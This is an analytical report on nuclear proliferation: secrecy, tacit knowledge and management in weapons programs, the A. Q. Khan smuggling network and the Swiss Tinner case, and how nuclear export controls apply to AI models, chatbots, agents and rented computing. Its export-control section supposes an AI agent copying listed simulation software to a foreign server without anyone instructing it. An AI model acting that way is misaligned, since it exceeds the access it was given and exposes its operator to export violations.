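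Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that a small terrorist group with stolen material could build a working bomb. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis that gave greater weight to the skills such a group would lack. Nobody is known to have tried, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), an article in a CIA journal, presents the most defensible position, which is that a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop a program but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. Other governments can use the delay. One of the article's examples is less convincing than it looks. Livermore's first two weapon tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but they had chosen to try unfamiliar designs, so the failures may have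 been due more to ambition than to missing skills.

### Management and the slowdown

Hymans (2012) finds in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that nuclear weapons programs became slower as information spread, which suggests that lack of information was not the main obstacle. Of 17 states that made a firm decision to build a bomb, the seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea) had succeeded by the time of the study, and those three took about 17 years on average.

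Hymans blames failed weapons programs on poor management. He argues that scientists do their best work when leaders give them a clear goal and leave technical decisions to them, as states with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to do. A leader who rules through personal loyalty interferes, promotes flatterers and frightens the people who know what is going wrong. Iraq, for example, spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. China succeeded even though Mao ruled this way, because Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the bomb program, protected his experts. They finished in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution, which would probably have wrecked the project.

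Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) gives less weight to money and the NPT as explanations. The states that failed to build nuclear weapons were, on average, richer when they started than those that succeeded, and the slowdown began when inspections were still weak. The IAEA did not discover Iraq's program until after the 1991 Gulf War.

The pattern rests on few cases, and bad management does not explain the whole slowdown. The 17-year average comes from three programs that took 5, 18 and 29 years. Several of the failures had causes other than bad management. South Korea gave up its project in the 1970s under heavy pressure from the United States, which defended it. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Brazil's effort ended as civilian government returned and relations with Argentina improved. Bad management does explain Iraq and Libya well, and probably Yugoslavia,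 where a Carnegie Endowment review (2013) also mentions the loss of scientists to the West.

### Could supply controls have stopped them?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, goes further and doubts that technology is still much of a barrier. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Ordinary industry has improved since the 1960s, which makes the same machine easier to build. The paper draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of them succeeded with minimal staff and equipment, of a kind that many developing countries could match today.

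On this view, export controls and secrecy worked at first but failed in the 1970s and 1980s. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that they valued their economic and security ties more than a weapon, and that the NPT and opinion against nuclear weapons also played a part. This view implies that governments should address the reasons states want a bomb. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that Americans have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand.

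Kemp and Hymans agree on a good deal, although Kemp thinks the bomb has become easier to build and Hymans thinks programs have become slower. Both think governments overrate the value of denying technology. Kemp also accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that did not.

Kemp's evidence is better on what states can do than on what they have done. Running thousands of centrifuges together for years is much harder than building one that works. The states that most wanted centrifuges for a weapon relied on foreign help rather than their own engineers. Pakistan used stolen designs and bought parts abroad, and Iran and Libya bought from Khan. If a domestic program had been as easy as Kemp suggests, their choice is hard to explain, because foreign purchases cost money and attract spies. Supply controls may therefore have helped by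 pushing these states toward suppliers whom intelligence services could watch.

### Four explanations compared

Hymans's argument about management fits best under engineering, because it concerns whether a state can carry out a difficult project once it has decided to.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | Weapons spread as secrets leak; states that get a design succeed quickly | Soviet espionage probably saved some time | France and China succeeded without a copied design; spread slowed as information became public |
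| Scarce material | Programs spend most of their effort on material; nobody without it gets a weapon | The Manhattan Project; Iraq; no terrorist group has a weapon | Japan, Germany and the Netherlands can make material and have no weapons |
| Hard engineering | Delays even with a design in hand; badly run programs fail | Britain, Pakistan, Libya | South Africa needed about five years with a small program |
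| Political choice, with inspection and alliances | Capable states abstain; programs stop when pressure or security changes | Sweden, Italy, South Korea; South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons | Iraq and Libya wanted weapons and failed; North Korea got them despite the pressure |

Secrecy alone is the weakest explanation. If it had been the main barrier, states with a stolen or donated design should have built a weapon much faster than the Americans, but none did. Proliferation should also have surged after the disclosures of the 1950s and 1970s, and it did not.

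The difficulty of obtaining material and engineering a weapon explains most of the record for poor or badly governed states. Lack of material alone may explain why terrorist groups have not built a bomb, since *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing it the most difficult step even for states. Neither obstacle explains much about Japan, Germany or Sweden, which had the industry and the scientists but decided that an American guarantee, neutrality or a good reputation was worth more than a bomb. Inspections supported that choice by giving each country some assurance that its neighbors had made it too.

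### How far was the knowledge controllable?

The vast industrial capacity needed to make nuclear weapons explains their rarity better than secrecy does. Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) give this explanation in *Existential threats beyond the bomb*. Yet writers on new technology often treat nuclear knowledge as something that governments managed to contain. The same paper calls for oversight now that people are gaining access to "previously well-controlled knowledge, tools, and applications". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* reports that experts at a 2026 roundtable described nuclear technology as tightly controlled by states and later by international organizations.

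Secrecy limited the spread of some kinds of knowledge. Governments kept detailed engineering drawings, test results and weapons software out of most hands for decades, and did the same with advanced centrifuges for some years. Secrecy did not protect the basic physics, which was public before the Manhattan Project began, or the general idea of a bomb, which three beginners could turn into a design by 1967.

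Secrecy and scarcity also overlap more than the table shows. Restricted Data has always covered the production of fissile material, so the material was scarce partly because the methods were secret. The centrifuge agreement of 1960 probably did more to prevent proliferation than the lawsuit over the hydrogen bomb, because it helped keep secret a way to produce fissile material, the step that most programs found hardest.

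Secrecy about weapon design would matter most if material stopped being scarce, for example after a large theft. The closest thing to a test came in 1990, when Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months of invading Kuwait, using a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied for research. According to Hymans, the attempt ran into technical problems and got almost nowhere. The Iraqis had already done years of design work, so their main obstacle was engineering. A group without that experience would have further to go, and keeping detailed designs secret is an easy way to avoid helping it.

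## What did the Khan network show about digital weapon designs?

A. Q. Khan's smuggling network showed that nuclear weapon designs can circulate as computer files, which no government can be sure of recovering. It also showed that a design is of little use to a buyer with no fissile material and a weak industry. Libya received weapon documents from the network in late 2001 or early 2002, and inspectors later found no sign that anyone there had worked from them. Nobody outside the network seems to know how many other copies exist.

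### From the Netherlands to three customers

Khan learned about centrifuges through an ordinary job at a Dutch engineering firm, which he joined in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and he saw centrifuge drawings there. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and was soon running its enrichment program. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

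Khan bought parts for Pakistan's program from European suppliers, and later used some of the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987 and more in the mid-1990s. North Korea received centrifuges and drawings around the end of that decade. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2004, Khan admitted selling to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but he retracted the confession in 2008.

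Libya is the best-documented customer, mainly because the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) sums up almost five years of inspections there. Khan first offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984. The official turned it down because Libya lacked the people and the industry. A second round of talks led to a deal, and in January 1991 Libya received drawings and some components. Libya decided the information was not worth what it had paid. UN sanctions then interrupted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya went back to the network in 1995.

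Khan's main intermediary was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), a judgment of Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht), describes how he coordinated the suppliers. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had pipework and gas-handling equipment made in South Africa. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss specialist in vacuum valves, and his sons Marco and Urs trained Libyan technicians, equipped workshops and supplied parts. The Tinners' accounts received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir's orders between 1996 and October 2002.

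### Paper in Libya, files elsewhere

In December 2003 Libya gave up its weapons program and handed the IAEA documents on how to design and make a nuclear explosive device. The agency sealed them, and they were taken out of Libya. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, identifies them in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008) as nearly complete blueprints for a Chinese warhead whose design Pakistan had acquired in the early 1980s. He thinks Khan offered the design as an incentive to buy his much more expensive centrifuges.

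The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination", and that this included information on weapon design. Some other members of the network also had documents on making and testing weapon components, which were more up to date than a related paper the agency had seen in Iran. According to Dawn, Iran said it had never asked for that paper and had found it among other documents it bought.

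Tahir told investigators that Urs Tinner had digitized centrifuge drawings for Khan and that the Libyans had received a set of the data. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court noted that Tahir's statements lacked the formal standing of testimony, but Urs Tinner admitted scanning documents. In December 2000, his father had digitized a diagram of a plant with 5,832 linked centrifuges.

Starting in 2004, Swiss investigators seized the Tinners' computers and papers. IAEA experts who examined them found plans for nuclear weapons, which neither the agency nor the Swiss government has disputed. Most other claims about the files are inferences or come from unnamed officials. Albright concluded that some of the designs showed smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the design found in Libya did, that they came from Pakistan's arsenal, and that they would have suited Iranian and North Korean missiles.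 Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* says American and UN officials had confirmed blueprints for at least two types of weapon.

Khan denied being the source, telling a Zurich newspaper that neither he nor Pakistan had anything to do with what the Tinners had, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*. He still seems the most likely source, but the Swiss trial did not settle the matter because all 13 charges about the Tinners' work for the network concerned centrifuges, not weapon designs.

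### How Switzerland tried to destroy every copy

The Swiss justice minister learned about the weapon plans from the US attorney general in July 2006. The United States suggested that Switzerland give them to a state entitled to have nuclear weapons, with Swiss prosecutors keeping access. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, never considered this proposal, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services. On 14 November 2007, the council ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinners, because nobody had separated the weapon plans from the other evidence in time.

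President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction on 23 May 2008. Time's *Swiss Shredded Nuke Documents* quotes him as saying that the papers posed "a considerable risk to the security of Switzerland" and the world. The parliamentary overseers accepted that there was a risk but called destroying all the evidence disproportionate. They had the better argument, since the plans had been in official hands for years without a serious security alert.

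The government also had not destroyed everything. On 16 December 2008, a prosecutor found 39 binders of copies in the locked archive of the federal prosecutor's office. According to the annual report of parliament's oversight committees, *Jahresbericht 2009 der Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und der Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte* (2010), the police had made this spare set in 2006 so that the prosecutors would not have to do their own copying, and the prosecutors put it in the archive for lack of space and forgot about it. Other copies from the case had reached two federal courts through appeals, and the destruction order missed those too.

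The binders held 103 pages of weapon plans, or 58 without duplicates. The Federal Council asked the IAEA whether Switzerland could legally keep them. The agency replied that having weapon documents was in principle incompatible with the duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state, though it mattered why the state had them. It added that destroying them was the safest course once a prosecution no longer needed them. Papers on enrichment were not forbidden, and Swiss law controlled them only when they crossed the border. A private person in Switzerland could therefore lawfully keep enrichment papers at home, although the government would not give documents of that kind to its own investigating judge.

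Swiss officials and the IAEA's expert also disagreed about how dangerous the weapon plans were. The justice ministry said the hundred or so pages could be used to build nuclear weapons if they fell into the wrong hands. The expert told the head of the parliamentary inquiry that the pages did not contain all the knowledge needed. The ministry was defending an unpopular decision, so the expert's judgment deserves more weight.

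Officials destroyed the 58 pages in 2013, with IAEA representatives present, after the judgments against the Tinners became final. They gave the agency a few enrichment documents at its request. The Conseil fédéral's *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) says that Switzerland then had no more documents due for destruction.

### Stopping a ship, deleting a file

Authorities can stop a shipment of equipment. In October 2003 they intercepted the *BBC China*, a German freighter sailing from Dubai to Libya, and had it diverted to an Italian port. It carried falsely declared parts that could have been used to assemble 2,208 centrifuges. The authorities seized most of the parts but missed some, which went on to Libya. In September 2004 South African police found 11 packed containers of equipment that the network had not managed to ship. Libya had no substitute for what it lost in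 these seizures, and it let the United States remove most of the equipment it already had.

The *BBC China* affair probably hastened Libya's decision to give up the program, though Libya had already been talking to Britain and the United States since March 2003.

Seizing a centrifuge leaves the buyer with one fewer, but deleting a design file has no comparable effect, because the holder can copy it in seconds and still keep the original. Police who seize a laptop learn that a design exists, but almost nothing about who else has it. The Swiss government could not find every copy in its own offices, where it had registers, locked doors and the power to give orders, and searching a smuggler's former customers is much harder.

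A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the designs found on the Tinners' computers. Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, thought it possible that other members of the network, or suspected customers such as Iran and North Korea, had received an advanced design. A diplomat quoted by Dawn said the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was offering a sophisticated design electronically. Albright also expected that the United States had obtained at least some of the files before the Swiss destroyed them. It has not been publicly proven that Iran, North Korea or anyone else bought these particular designs, but it cannot be ruled out.

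### What Libya got for its money

Libya tried to buy a complete route to the bomb. The network placed orders with suppliers in 13 countries, so Libya needed to make very little itself. The IAEA's findings show how far it got:

| What Libya acquired | What it had achieved by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|
| 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type (L-1) and parts for 200 more | One successful test of a single machine, by October 2000; three linked groups begun, none finished |
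| Two centrifuges of a newer type (L-2), and many parts from an order for 10,000 | No complete machines from the order, because the rotating parts never came |
| About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | No enriched uranium, and no ability to make more of the gas |
| A small plant for processing uranium, bought in 1986 | Partly assembled, never operated |
| Documents on designing and making a weapon | No sign of any work based on them |

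The IAEA also judged that Libya could not have designed or made weapon components. It reached this conclusion after its inspectors visited military workshops, research institutes and universities, including some involved in Libya's missile program.

Libya had already failed to use one set of plans. In the 1980s it obtained detailed microfiche designs for four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. Engineers in another country had drawn them in 1986 without knowing who the client was. Some of the most sensitive parts of the designs were missing, and the IAEA found no equipment or building in Libya that matched the plans. Libya also employed a foreign centrifuge expert for about ten years, until 1992, but had no working centrifuge when he left.

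This is good evidence that purchases cannot make up for a lack of engineers, the obstacle that the first Libyan official had recognized in 1984. It also agrees with the older cases in which the need for tacit knowledge slowed programs that already had a design. It is much weaker evidence about the value of the weapon documents, because Libya said it had never tried to use them and they arrived only about two years before the program ended. The IAEA called Libya's statement "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim but nothing credible against it.

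A weapon design would be more useful to a country that already had enriched uranium and experienced engineers. It could save such a country some failed experiments, and a design for a smaller warhead could help it fit the weapon on a missile, one of the harder problems left. Albright's worry about Iran and North Korea is therefore reasonable even though Libya got nothing from its documents.

### Light sentences

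The Tinners agreed to a shortened trial. In September 2012 the court sentenced Urs to 50 months in prison, Marco to 41 months, and Friedrich to a suspended term of 24 months. All three went free because of the plea bargain and the time they had already spent in detention, according to AFP's *Switzerland sentences three in Libyan nuclear case* (2012).

The Swiss Federal Criminal Court thought the prison terms were too low. Based on what the Tinners had admitted, it would have given the sons about five years and their father clearly more. It accepted the deal because the prosecutors expected serious difficulty proving their case at a full trial, and because more of the charges would soon be too old to prosecute. The destruction of evidence had made the case harder to prove. The Tinners had worked with American intelligence, and Urs said he had sabotaged equipment, but the files that might have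 shown whether they helped to expose Libya's program had been destroyed. The judges refused to reduce the sentences for this cooperation, which was an offense under Swiss law.

Other members of the network received no harsher punishment. A German court convicted Lerch in 2008, also in a shortened trial. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without trial and released him in 2008. Pakistan pardoned Khan but kept him under house arrest until 2009, and never let the IAEA question him in person.

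These cases were hard to prosecute because the network split the work among people who could each claim to know little. A valve or a machine tool has many lawful uses, and Urs Tinner said he did not learn that the centrifuges were for Libya until shortly before the authorities stopped the ship.

### What governments changed

Intelligence services had watched Khan for decades. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest him in 1975 so it could follow his activities. The CIA calls the network's eventual breakup a success, and Dawn quotes its claim to have "played a key role". But Libya received its weapon documents while Western services were already investigating the network, and Albright believes the Tinners never told the CIA about the designs on their computers. An agency that waits to identify every supplier can still seize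 the last shipment, but by then there may be copies of the files anywhere.

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, a few months before the *BBC China* sailed. More than 100 governments have since endorsed it and promised to help stop suspicious cargo, though it gives them no new legal powers. The Khan affair helped persuade the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540 in April 2004.

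The IAEA set up a unit in 2004 to analyze nuclear trade. It asks governments and companies to report suspicious inquiries, including those that never led to a sale, because a refused order can still reveal what a secret program needs. Reporting is voluntary, and the unit will not see a design that one person emails to another. But anyone who wants to build from it still has to buy machines and materials, and the unit may learn of some of those purchases.

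## Do nuclear export controls cover AI models and software?

Nuclear export controls cover an AI model if it contains specific, unpublished information about a controlled item such as an enrichment plant. They can also cover a model if the exporter knows it will help a weapons program. No entry on the nuclear control lists is known to mention AI. A general-purpose model trained on public text therefore needs no nuclear export license, but a model that an enrichment company has trained on its own engineering files almost certainly does. Chatbots and AI agents are harder to classify because it is often unclear what has been exported.

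### What the texts control

The NPT's rule is the narrowest, since Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee's trigger list cover only material and equipment. In a 2022 statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Argentina, speaking for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, told the treaty's parties that the article does not cover technology, "such as design information to build a reactor". On that reading, Article III.2 does not cover AI models either, whatever they contain.

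The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254, go further and also control technology and software connected with the listed items. Part 1 deals with items made especially for nuclear use, and Part 2 with dual-use items such as precise machine tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which are Part 1, give the main terms these meanings:

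- "Technology" is "specific information required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. It can be technical data, such as plans and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting.
- "Software" is one or more computer programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out.
- "Development" means all phases before production, including design research and prototypes.
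- "Production" means all phases of making the item, including assembly, testing and quality assurance.
- "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "or refurbishing".

Part 2, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), has nearly identical definitions, but its list under "use" ends in "and refurbishing". The US Commerce Department interprets that "and" to mean that information about a dual-use machine generally counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities in the list. A chatbot that explained only how to operate the machine would therefore usually be outside the control.

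Both parts exclude information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. Part 2 also exempts software that shops sell to anyone and buyers can install without much help. None of these exemptions depends on how dangerous the information is. For example, exporting the reprocessing methods that France published in the 1950s normally requires no license today.

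An AI model's parameters do not fit these definitions well. They are a long list of numbers, so they are hard to call a program, although the code that runs them is one. The parameters fit better under technical data, which the Group defines by examples and which can be recorded on any device. The examples include "models", along with "diagrams" and "formulae", but the drafters surely meant representations of a design.

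Since 2004 the guidelines have also had a catch-all clause, under which governments should require a license for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes research on a nuclear explosive device. The clause is important for weapon designs because neither list has an entry for a complete weapon. Governments protect the designs mainly through secrecy laws, such as the American law on Restricted Data. In practice, applying the catch-all depends on what the exporter or the licensing office knows about the customer.

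### Exports without a shipment

An intangible transfer is an export of software or information by email, download, telephone or training, with no physical shipment. Under the EU's dual-use export law, Regulation 2021/821, making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export.

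CISS, a research institute in Pakistan, argues that export control systems are geared to the physical movement of goods and are vulnerable to AI and cloud tools. This is a reasonable criticism of enforcement, though the rules themselves control information however it travels. Customs officers can open a container, but nobody routinely searches email for reactor drawings, so the system relies on companies to recognize that they hold controlled information and apply for a license.

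Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices* page includes a paper on intangible transfers that members endorsed in July 2025. Canada has published guidance on moving controlled technology to the cloud and storing it there, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Navigating Export Controls In The Clouds* (2026). At an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency briefing (NEA, 2026), officials and companies said intangible transfers were one of the factors complicating export controls on nuclear trade.

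### Five cases

The guidelines take effect through national law. The EU regulation includes the Group's lists in its Annex I. The United States divides export controls among three agencies, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Energy Department regulates unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under 10 CFR Part 810, the NRC regulates nuclear equipment and material, and the Commerce Department regulates dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

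To classify a case, an exporter must determine what leaves the country, whether it is specific to a listed item, and whether it is already public. The table covers only cases in which the exporter has no reason to suspect a weapons program.

| Case | What is exported, and by whom | License under the guidelines? | EU regulation | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight general model trained on public text | Parameters and code, by the developer who posts them | No | No | No |
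| Model tuned on a company's controlled enrichment data | Parameters that may contain the data, by the company | Yes, if users could recover controlled information | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition; Part 810 requires specific approval for every country |
| Hosted chatbot that answers a foreign user | The answer, by the provider | Only if the answer contains specific, unpublished technology | As under the guidelines | As under the guidelines; Part 810 or the EAR, depending on the subject |
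| Listed simulation program run by an AI agent | The program if the agent copies it abroad, otherwise the results; by the company that runs the agent | Yes for a copy; for results, if they are controlled technology | As under the guidelines; remote access may also count | Yes for a copy; running it for a foreign enrichment project is assistance under Part 810 |
| Cloud service that only rents computing power | A service; the provider exports no listed item | No | Normally no | Normally no |

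A general model trained on public websites and books, like a university library, is not specific to an enrichment plant. It therefore falls outside the definition of technology, and the developer does not need the public-domain exclusion. This matters because some open-weight models have terms that limit who may pass them on, and lawyers could dispute whether those models are in the public domain. They could also dispute the status of a leaked online document in the model's training data, because the Group's definition of "in the public domain" does not specify who must have made the information available, or whether they had the right to.

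Training a copy of that model on controlled data changes the answer. Suppose a European enrichment company tunes it on drawings of its centrifuges and sends it to a contractor in Brazil. If the contractor could extract controlled details from the model, the company has exported them, much as if it had sent an encrypted archive with the key. If the company had used only a few unclassified letters to tune the model to its house style, it would probably need no license. The company can test the model before sending it, but failing to extract a drawing does not prove that nobody else could, so a careful company would treat the model like the data it was trained on.

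The company may have needed a license earlier, when it uploaded the drawings to an AI developer's servers outside the EU. Posting the tuned model publicly online would not avoid the license requirement, because a European government can treat publication as an export, as the Dutch government did with influenza research.

The conditions for such a license would be strict. Under Part 1, a supplier should refuse to transfer enrichment technology unless the receiving state is an NPT party in full compliance and accepts comprehensive safeguards. The state also needs an additional protocol or, in the meantime, an arrangement such as the regional inspection system that Brazil shares with Argentina. Even then, suppliers should as far as practicable avoid transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology" for established enrichment methods. A model trained on centrifuge drawings might contain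 such technology. An American company would need specific approval from the Energy Department even for a close ally, and it could not send classified centrifuge data under an ordinary license.

Under Part 2, approval to export a dual-use machine also covers the minimum technology the same customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. An AI maintenance assistant supplied with the machine should therefore need no separate license if it is limited to that information, but it would need one if it could also explain how to build the machine.

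### Chatbots, agents and rented computers

A hosted chatbot's parameters stay on the provider's servers, and only its answers cross the border. Most answers about nuclear subjects repeat public information. But if an answer contains specific, unpublished information about a listed item, the provider has transferred technology, probably without knowing it. This could happen if someone trained the model on controlled files, or if a user's employer connected it to a folder of them. In the second case, the exporter is more likely to be the employer than the provider.

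It could also happen because the model combined public facts into something nobody had published, and the guidelines do not make clear whether such an answer is in the public domain. A regulator could reasonably argue that public sources do not make an unpublished design public. The provider could reply that the user was free to read the same sources. The regulator's reading fits the text better, because the test is whether the information itself is available, but the provider would have no practical way to check each answer against everything ever published.

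Licensing also depends on knowing who the customer is. Before approving a dual-use transfer, a government should obtain a statement of where and how the customer will use the item, and an assurance that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will be used in a nuclear explosive activity. A chatbot provider may know only a user's email address, and no office could license answers one at a time. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions is more practical, but it is the developer's own safeguard and does not replace a license where the law requires one.

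If an AI agent exports listed software, the company that gave it access is responsible, because the agent is not a legal person. Suppose a company owns a program specially designed to simulate an enrichment plant and lets an agent run it for customers. If the agent copies the program to a server abroad, the company has exported listed software, even if no employee told the agent to copy it.

If the program stays in its home country and the agent sends a foreign customer only the results, those results may be design data for a listed plant and need a license as technology. It is less clear whether letting the customer operate the program remotely requires a license. The EU's wording about making software available electronically could cover it, while the Commerce Department has generally not treated access without a copy as an export of the software. Part 810 avoids this difficulty because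 it covers assistance as well as files.

A company that rents out processors does not send its customers any listed item. Since 2009 the Commerce Department has advised that providing computing capacity is a service and not an export. If a customer uploads controlled files to a foreign data center, the customer is the exporter. The Group's catch-all clause also does little to control these rentals, because it concerns the transfer of items.

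The answer would be different if the provider knew of a weapons program. American law forbids US persons to provide services that they know will support nuclear weapons work in most countries, even if they export nothing. The EU regulation covers technical assistance in similar circumstances, but it is doubtful whether renting out a processor counts as technical assistance. Separate American controls on advanced chips can apply to the hardware in a data center, regardless of what customers use it for.

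### The American control on model weights

In January 2025 the United States briefly took a different approach, controlling AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule mainly concerned chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Weights are the main part of a model's parameters, and the "E" classified them as technology, not software. Exporters would have needed a license for nearly every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied or partner countries and territories. The department was concerned, among other things, that advanced models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

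Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since controlling them would have achieved little.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. By then Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as president. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. They announced no replacement control on model weights.

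Instead, the department issued guidance on chips and computing. It warned in one document that a company might need a license to provide computing power for training AI models for customers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, if the company knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Later US measures have also focused on chips and access to them. A model that contains controlled nuclear technology is still subject to the ordinary rules.

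The weights entry would have worked poorly as a nuclear control. It would have required a license for a very large model containing only information available in public libraries, but not for a small model trained on centrifuge drawings, which would have been far below the threshold. The entry made more sense as a precaution against unknown dangers from the most capable models than as a way to stop the spread of a known technology.

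### How the Group changes its lists

A change to the nuclear lists usually begins with technical experts, who advise the Group's consultative body. The annual plenary meeting then decides by consensus. According to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the Group posts agreed changes on its website each year and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years. Each government chooses whether to act on the changes when the Group posts them or wait for the IAEA to publish them. The IAEA last did so on 21 April 2026.

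Implementation can take years. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a US rule that adopted changes from the June 2019 and June 2022 plenaries and took effect more than three years after the first. That pace is adequate for industrial equipment, which changes slowly, but AI developers replace their models several times in three years.

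Most changes are also much smaller than a new entry for AI would be. In 2025, for example, the plenary amended the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. Members adjusted the temperature range to match how the machines work, and added helium.

Russia, like every other member, could veto an AI entry. The Soviet Union took part in the Group's founding meetings in 1975, and Russia has remained a member during its war in Ukraine. The members still agreed on technical details in 2023, 2024 and 2025. An AI entry would be more political, and Russia might not be the only government to object. The United States also voted against the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, and its Commerce Department had just abandoned its own control on model weights.

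The Group's public record contains no sign that such a proposal exists. The IAEA circulated the Group's description of its own work as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The description covers the plenaries up to 2025 and does not list AI among their results. The Group's slides from the NPT review conference in May 2026 do not mention AI either. The Group may have discussed AI in private, since its meetings are confidential and its technical experts can be asked whether the lists take account of emerging technologies.

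The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, has been more open about the subject. The chair of one of its plenaries reported discussions on the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI, according to the *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The Article IV dispute

Adding AI to a control list would also revive the dispute over Article IV of the NPT. Maletta and colleagues note that the Non-Aligned Movement claims a right under that article to training, research and scientific support as well as equipment. A general-purpose model can provide much of that support, so restricting one would be easier to challenge under Article IV than restricting a centrifuge part.

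China has extended the complaint beyond nuclear trade with General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses of technology in general. The 2021 resolution urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Most Western governments voted against it. However, China does not object to export controls in principle. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) page praises the Group's role in preventing proliferation and calls China's own controls on nuclear technology stringent. China's resolutions seem to be partly a response to American restrictions on other technologies, such as advanced chips.

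Suppliers reply that controls make trade possible. In the account the IAEA circulated, the Group says that cooperation is the principle and that restrictions are exceptions to it. It also says that members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programs. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) calls effective export controls central to peaceful cooperation. Governments are more willing to sell a reactor if they trust the buyer and know that competitors will demand the same assurances.

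This is a good reply for reactors and enrichment equipment, though the Group's account does not give the number of refusals and cannot include buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. It would be much less convincing for general AI models. A license requirement would affect hospitals and universities with no connection to nuclear energy, and the 2025 American rule would have sorted countries mainly by their relations with Washington rather than their safeguards records.

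Some members of the Group share the developing states' concern. South Africa's foreign minister, opening the 2025 plenary, insisted that controls must not deny developing countries "advanced technologies required for peaceful purposes" (Lamola, 2025, *Minister Ronald Lamola*). South Africa, too, can block a new entry.

### Would a separate entry help?

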